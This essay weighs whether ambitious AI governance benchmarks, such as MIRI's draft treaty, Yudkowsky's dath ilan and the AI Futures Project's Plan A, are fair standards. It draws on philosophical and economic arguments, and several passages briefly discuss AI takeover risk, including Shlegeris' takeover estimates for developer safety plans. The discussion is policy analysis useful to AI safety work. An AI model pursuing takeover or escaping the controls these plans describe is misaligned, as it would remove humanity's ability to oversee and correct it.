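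The Biological Weapons Convention had no formal system of verification, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. When governments tried to add one in the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against it because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Belfield. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. AI companies have even more valuable secrets and could make the same argument against inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a surprise inspection of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that no such inspection has taken place. A similar right in an AI treaty would deter cheating only if governments were willing to use it.

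## Whether the benchmarks are fair

No precedent matches the difficulty of restraining AI, so critics are likely to call it unfair to measure the world against MIRI's treaty or Yudkowsky's imagined civilization. They argue that nobody can meet such a benchmark, that comparing reality with an ideal proves nothing, that the benchmark assumes a disputed danger is real, or that its author has mixed hopes with forecasts.

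### Whether anyone can do what is asked

Under the principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Immanuel Kant, people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. A person who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, but they may still have a duty to throw a rope or shout for help. The principle therefore often reduces a demand without removing it.

A government that could sign a treaty but doesn't want to is unlike the person who can't swim. Its unwillingness explains its failure to sign but does not excuse it, just as greed does not excuse theft. The philosopher David Estlund calls a standard "hopeless" if people could meet it but never will, and he argues that such a standard may still be correct.

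Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood, also philosophers, suggest counting an action as feasible if people would have a reasonable chance of succeeding if they tried. This test helps interpret the AI Futures Project's estimate that something like Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening, because that estimate combines the chance that governments try with the chance that they succeed if they do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they seriously try, and a 50% chance that they succeed if they do. The plan then has only a 10% chance of happening, but the 50% chance of success makes it feasible enough to ask of them.

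People are also bad at judging what governments will be able to do after a shock. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader, Dave Kasten, comparing most verdicts on the plan to opinions given in January 2020 about whether Trump would pay large Covid unemployment benefits. Its author thinks people should have been able to predict those benefits, but admits that he didn't. This is a good reason not to call Plan A impossible, though most policies that look impossible never happen.

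It is harder to say what a civilization can do, and so what to blame it for, because unlike a company or government it has no way to make a decision and carry it out. Altman could stop OpenAI's training runs, and Trump could offer China inspections, but neither could halt AI worldwide. After a catastrophe, each could truthfully say that he had been unable to prevent it alone. Nobody would then be to blame, even though people could have prevented the catastrophe by acting together.

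In 1970, the philosopher Virginia Held argued that a group of strangers can be responsible for failing to organize itself. In her example, passengers in a subway car watch one person attack another, although a few of them acting together could easily stop him. Applied to AI, her argument replaces one impossible duty with many that particular actors can carry out. A president can open talks on verification, a company can admit inspectors, and a legislator can write a bill. It is fair to blame them for not doing these things, and much less fair to blame any of them for the absence of a worldwide halt.

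Some statements about civilization blame nobody. For example, "children ought not to get cancer" means that the world would be better if they didn't. "A sane world would have stopped by now" may be the same sort of claim. If so, the principle that "ought" implies "can" doesn't count against it, but the claim also doesn't imply that anyone should do anything.

### Compared with what

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized what he called the "nirvana" approach to public policy. Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms invest too little in invention compared with an ideal allocation of resources. Demsetz replied that the ideal was not available, so the useful comparison was between real institutions, each with its own faults. He argued that a gap between the market and the ideal did not show that a government agency would do better.

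Demsetz named three mistakes that people make when they compare reality with an ideal, and all three are tempting in debates about AI:

- **The grass is always greener.** Someone sees that companies are racing recklessly and concludes that governments would do better. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes an objection of this kind to Plan A. As quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he thinks the horrors of the past came more often from the machinery of the state than from commerce.
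- **The free lunch.** Someone counts the benefits of a halt and forgets what it would cost.
- **People could be different.** Someone recommends an arrangement that would work only if people had other motives or abilities. Dath ilan is an extreme case.

The nirvana objection is a good reply to anyone who treats how far Earth falls short of dath ilan as an argument for a particular policy. It is weaker against Plan A, because the AI Futures Project compares its proposal with four alternatives that governments might choose. But the comparison unfairly favors Plan A, in which America makes only good decisions. In the accounts of the plans where talks fail, a typical American government refuses to let China verify American compliance. It would be fairer to compare how the same government would perform under each plan.

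Opponents of Plan A sometimes make the nirvana mistake too. The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that the plan is meant to avoid authoritarianism but calls its actual proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He wants AI safety within a free, decentralized society with checks and balances. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* objects that he compares the plan with a world in which AI advances at full speed without major restrictions and nothing goes seriously wrong. Naam replies that he sees no good evidence that AI will improve explosively, so he considers that world the likely one. His disagreement is more about how large the risk is than about the plan's drawbacks.

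### When a step toward the ideal makes things worse

Even if everyone agrees on the ideal, moving closer to it can do harm. "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, shows that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy. In a textbook example, a monopolist's factory pollutes a river. The ideal has neither monopoly nor pollution, but if nobody can control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may make matters worse, because competing firms would produce and pollute more.

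A careful AI developer that stops alone could have a similar effect. Suppose two companies are racing to build superintelligence. If the careful one gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If the careless one does, it is 40%. The careful company has a 60% chance of winning, so the overall risk is:

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28%

If both companies stop, neither can cause the catastrophe. If only the careful one stops, the careless one is certain to win and the risk rises to 40%, even though half of the ideal has been achieved.

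With these invented numbers, stopping alone would also help if the careful company's example had more than a 30% chance of persuading the other to stop, because the risk would then fall below 28%. It would help too if the careless company, no longer under pressure, took enough extra care to bring its own risk below 28%.

Anthropic relied on an argument like this when it dropped its promise to pause. The argument is legitimate, but any company can use it by declaring itself the careful one. If two companies each believe they are the careful one, both will keep going, and at least one will be wrong. Outsiders cannot check the figures, which depend on how dangerous each company's future systems would be.

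Lipsey and Lancaster showed that a step toward the ideal isn't necessarily an improvement, but they did not show that such steps usually do harm. Some steps toward a slowdown, such as agreeing with China on how to test models, look safe to take alone. The effect of others, such as one careful company's withdrawal from the race, depends heavily on what everybody else does.

### A danger that not everyone believes in

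*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Timothy B. Lee, who was unsure where to begin with Plan A because he doesn't believe in nearly omnipotent AI. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between himself and people who do. In his experience, these views are so deeply intuitive that people struggle to discuss them, and each side is baffled by the other and can't quite believe it is serious.

For a reader who agrees with Lee, Plan A sets a standard for dealing with a danger that doesn't exist. Such a reader wouldn't count falling short of it as a failure, and might think that meeting it would be a mistake. Others object to particular parts of the forecast. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the plan's economic argument weak even for someone who accepts the technological one, and wonders what that means for the recommendations that depend on it.

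In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander concedes that if AI is on track only for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything and none of this really matters". This understates the plan's downside, because governments that carried out the plan in such a world would build a huge inspection system and give up useful progress for nothing.

An author can avoid begging the question by stating the benchmark as a conditional, such as "if the chance of catastrophe is 10% or more, governments should agree to a verified slowdown." Lee could accept that sentence and deny that the chance is that high. He and the author would then know that they disagree only about how likely catastrophe is.

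Many people are unsure whether the condition holds. Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes that he has no idea whether AI is a normal technology or superintelligence is coming by 2030. He would side with the plan's detractors if he were confident of the former, and would be closer to the AI Futures Project if he were confident of the latter. In that case, he would consider the project's plan naive but every other option "naive squared".

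Buterin suggests that skeptics and worriers agree in advance on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an extraordinarily severe pandemic. If enough of them occurred within some period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown. Skeptics could agree because they expect the triggers not to happen, and worriers because they expect them to. At least one skeptical reader of Plan A has similarly offered to support some international agreements if AI pushed yearly growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%.

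The survey favors the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honor it, given how many supposed red lines people have already crossed with little hesitation. Unemployment might also rise too late to serve as a trigger if an intelligence explosion took only months and happened mostly inside the companies. Someone who fears that outcome would need triggers that measure AI research itself, like the warning signs Wagman proposes for a US–China pact.

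### Hope and forecast in one story

The AI Futures Project hired Richard Ngo to criticize drafts of AI 2040, then asked him to publish the objections it had not resolved. In his essay *Selective Optimism*, he argues that the scenario is an "optimistic forecast" rather than a forecast or a set of recommendations. He sees an advantage in this, because a story can show how the many details of a good future might fit together. The drawback is that readers cannot tell which parts the authors hope for and which are concessions to realism.

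Ngo's main example is the ending, in which people hand control to AIs in 2040. This could be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one that seemed easiest to persuade people to accept. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and they hand over control the next year. He doubts that most ordinary people could understand and consent to such a change so quickly.

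It isn't even clear how much control people give up. Ngo describes the ending as handing over control of the world, but in Alexander's account people go on making policy. Both worked on the project, so the difference between their accounts supports Ngo's complaint.

He also thinks that any optimistic forecast involves a political choice about how much to hope for. The scenario contains phrases like "five centuries in five years", and he doubts that even people who favor faster progress want that. The authors might answer that nothing slower is politically feasible. Ngo worries that people known for their concern about safety help make slower and more democratic outcomes look unrealistic by writing as if this were true. He advised the authors to remove every date after the deal, since the pace after that should depend on how alignment research goes and what citizens vote for.

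Krier makes a similar charge and adds that the detail in such stories creates a false sense of coherence. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* regrets not separating description from recommendation more clearly, and points to a supplement on the plan's assumptions, written partly for this purpose. But it considers the problem inherent in the format, and calls scenarios the worst way to recommend AI policy "except for all the other ways". It argues that most policy papers let their writers avoid making any real claims about the future.

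They also deny that a scenario can be made to support anything. Several times while writing, they found that an idea they liked was inconsistent with another part of the plan, and they had to choose between the two. They quote Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. The Allies' plan for the invasion of Normandy quickly diverged from events, as its planners had expected, but the Allies could not have coordinated the invasion without a plan.

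This is a good defense of writing detailed plans and a weaker defense of the story form. The officers who planned Normandy did not have to guess which parts of the document were orders. MIRI's draft treaty is also detailed, and a reader can tell exactly what it recommends, though it shows much less of what life under it would be like. A supplement on assumptions helps only the small share of readers who open it. The survey supports the AI Futures Project's decision to include dates, predicting that critics would otherwise have complained first about their absence.

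Ngo thinks it is a mistake to treat a race between the US and China as the default. He expects AI to disrupt politics in both countries so much that they become cautious well before superintelligence. He compares the plan's reasoning to that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who, in Ngo's account, followed a flawed game-theoretic argument far enough to favor a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The two superpowers managed to avoid nuclear war. If governments plan on the assumption that their rival will race, the assumption may come true. The survey argues that dropping the race assumption would have been worse, because readers in Washington would have dismissed the scenario at once.

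### Professor Procrastinate

Ngo and the AI Futures Project disagree partly about how much to adjust a recommendation to what people will actually do. Philosophers have argued about a simpler version of this question since 1986, when Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described the hypothetical case of Professor Procrastinate.

A journal asks the professor to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has plenty of time. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing prevents him from doing so. If he declines, the editor will find somebody less qualified who will do a decent job.

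Possibilists say that the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that he ought to decline, because they judge each option by what would in fact follow from it. Both positions are awkward, since the actualist lets the professor use his laziness as an excuse for turning down work he could easily do, and the possibilist gives him advice that will leave the book without a review.

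A slowdown treaty raises the same question, with higher stakes. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if governments adopt only modest domestic rules. If they sign a slowdown and keep to it, the risk is 10%. If they sign one that later collapses, leaving the world with far more chips than before, it is 45%. A possibilist would tell them to sign, because signing and complying is the best they can do. For an actualist, it depends on the chance q that they will comply. With these invented figures, signing lowers the risk when:

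10q + 45(1 − q) < 30

This is true if q is above about 43%.

The professor's problem is his own future behavior, while a president who signs a treaty also depends on Xi, Congress and later presidents. Even a possibilist need not assume that the president controls other people's choices. Advice should therefore take as given whatever its recipient cannot change. An employee of an AI company has to treat government policy as largely fixed, which is why Greenblatt recommends that people focus on what companies might do with little political support.

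Plan A roughly follows this rule, because it idealizes only America's choices. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what his group recommends. That is a sensible way to advise America if America is a single agent, but the scenario also needs wise voters and legislators. Alexander's "excuse" for this is that AI forecasting tools might advise voters, politicians and journalists so well that the political system starts to work better. If that doesn't happen, a president who adopts Plan A may be unable to carry it out.

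An adviser can combine the two schools' answers. A friend could tell the professor that he ought to write the review, but that he should decline if he isn't going to write it. The same approach works for AI. A verified slowdown would be best, and if governments won't keep to one, certain smaller measures are next best. Recommending only the slowdown may encourage a treaty that collapses, but advisers who recommend only the smaller measures accept the expected failure in advance, and if enough advisers do this, nobody will ask governments for anything better.

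### Against lowered expectations

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has described this happening to him. In a 2023 talk, he set out the plan he then favored for a company about to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. In a note added to the published version, he said his attitude to the plan's dangers now seemed "way too blasé". He put the chance of AI takeover at 10–20% if companies followed a plan of this kind and deployed such AI within ten years, and he called that risk totally unacceptable.

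He gave three reasons for having lost sight of that. His own estimate of the danger used to be much higher, so 10–20% felt low. He also often argued with people who were more pessimistic than he was, which put him in the habit of explaining why a plan might work. And he saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and left it to others to prevent bad situations. He recognized his mistake mainly by talking to Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies. He thought a plan like his probably could not meet the standards she had in mind.

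Shlegeris then suggested that people worried about takeover should perhaps try to reduce the overall risk to about 1%, not just to 10%. He proposed spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year, and requiring much better arguments that a system is safe. But he kept working on the original plan because he expected companies to do something even riskier without it. The benchmark still kept him from presenting an emergency measure as a good outcome, and it gave him other things to ask for.

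He describes only his own thinking, but the mechanism is probably common. Someone who compares each proposal only with slightly worse ones will gradually come to regard the best of them as good. A fixed standard makes this harder. It also shows how far each policy falls short, which a ranking of available policies does not. Compulsory testing may well be the best bill Congress could pass next year and still do very little about a 30% risk, and people need to know both.

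Kokotajlo defends ambitious recommendations more directly, telling Axios that it is still good to recommend "what would actually be good", even to an audience that will probably not listen. One reason is that the audience may change its mind. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready at that point determines what happens next. Alexander also sees Plan A as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician promises a data center ban or a job retraining program, Alexander wants voters to ask where the policy ultimately leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A.

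Recommending the ideal also has drawbacks. Officials may stop listening to a group whose proposals seem absurd, and working on a grand treaty leaves less time for a modest bill. People may also confuse what is admirable with what is likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organization Apollo Research, first thought Plan A was unrealistic because too many improbable things had to go right. He later decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that Plan A was the best plan available. He could have been right both times. If a plan needs five independent steps that each have a 60% chance of success, it will work about 8% of the time. It may still be the best option, but people would need to prepare for it to fail.

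### Directions instead of destinations

Some disagreements about the ideal would not matter if everybody agreed on which way to move. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, propose judging AI policy this way. They compare their method to a vector field, which assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political position, and its arrow shows how somebody who holds that position should change it if superintelligence is on the way.

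They express the idea as a function. Someone who thinks governments should give an aim emphasis X today should favor emphasis f(X) under the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. For example, suppose two politicians rate the importance of international coordination at 2 and 6 out of 10. If the approach of superintelligence is a reason to add 3 points, they should move to 5 and 9. They still disagree, but both can see that a government that cut its spending on diplomacy would be moving in the wrong direction. The method works only if these shifts follow some pattern across ideologies. If superintelligence had completely different implications for every ideology, one would have to examine each separately.

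Bostrom and colleagues find that several aims become more important from many starting points, including working carefully on AI safety and avoiding catastrophic coordination failures. By this measure, the US–China dialogue of 2026 is progress, though it falls far short of a verified slowdown. An observer can say so without first deciding whether MIRI's treaty or Plan A is the right goal, and a government can respond to the criticism one step at a time.

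The method has serious limits as a replacement for an ideal. It assumes that superintelligence may arrive this century, so it does nothing to persuade Lee. Some of the arrows conflict, since Bostrom and his coauthors also think that people who care about their own survival have a reason to want superintelligence soon enough to save their lives. And one arrow can lead to opposite policies. They suggest improving global institutions to prevent coordination failures, but they also mention letting one actor gain a decisive advantage that it could use to stabilize the world. Plan A is meant to prevent any one actor from gaining such an advantage.

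Directions also don't specify how far to go. A country could move the right way every year and still face a catastrophe because it moved too slowly. Judging whether a response is adequate requires a level of risk to compare it with, which directions don't provide.

### Four tests of a usable benchmark

The objections suggest how an author can make a benchmark usable. The author should name the agents who are supposed to act, so that readers can ask whether they are able to, and state the risk the benchmark assumes, so that skeptics know what they are rejecting. People should be able to meet part of the benchmark without making things worse. The author should also specify what would count as meeting it, so that readers can tell its goals from background description.

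Dath ilan and Plan A do very differently on these tests.

| Test | Dath ilan | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Names its agents | Only fictional ones | The American and Chinese governments |
| States its assumed risk | Implied, without a figure | Yes, though its authors' estimates differ |
| Can be met in part | Mostly not | Yes, if the parts come in the right order |
| Specifies what counts as meeting it | A 97% chance of success, which nobody can measure | Clear for chips, vague for alignment |

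In dath ilan, the response comes from the Keepers and the legislators who trust them. Earth has no institution with the Keepers' authority, so nobody can read the story as a list of duties. The story's 97% figure describes the result of generations of secret work, not the danger that work removed. Readers have to look to Yudkowsky's essays to learn how large he thinks that danger is.

Copying dath ilan piece by piece would also be dangerous. A government that hid the subject from the public without having trustworthy Keepers would remove the scrutiny that might catch its mistakes. A country that was alone in stopping work on better chips would leave the race to others. Moving more talented people into alignment research is one of the few parts that would probably help by itself. The last test has the odd problem that ordinary dath ilani never hear of the danger, so an Earth that matched dath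 ilan perfectly would look to most of its inhabitants as if it were doing nothing.

Plan A assigns actions to real actors, though it could distinguish more sharply between what a president, Congress and the companies would each have to do. It states its assumption that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and gives the team's estimates of the risk that would remain. It also reports "heated disagreement" within the team about how an intelligence explosion would unfold, so the plan does not rest on a single forecast.

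Plan A can be met in part, but the order of the steps matters. Registering chips would be useful even if governments never agreed on a ceiling, but publishing the companies' research before anyone had limited training could speed up every competitor, including secret ones. A government starting with part of the plan would need to know which steps are safe on their own. Greenblatt thinks verification and transparency together would achieve a good deal, but that is only the start of an answer.

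On the final test, the plan is precise where inspectors can count things. Each government could check whether the other had registered 98.5% of its chips. Other parts are much looser, such as a heavy tax on AI persuasion, which the authors told Krier they don't love and want somebody to improve. The largest gap is in the condition for ending the halt, which requires people to be confident that their AIs are aligned. Without an agreed measure of that confidence, the two governments could comply with every part that inspectors can check and still disagree about whether it was time to build superintelligence.
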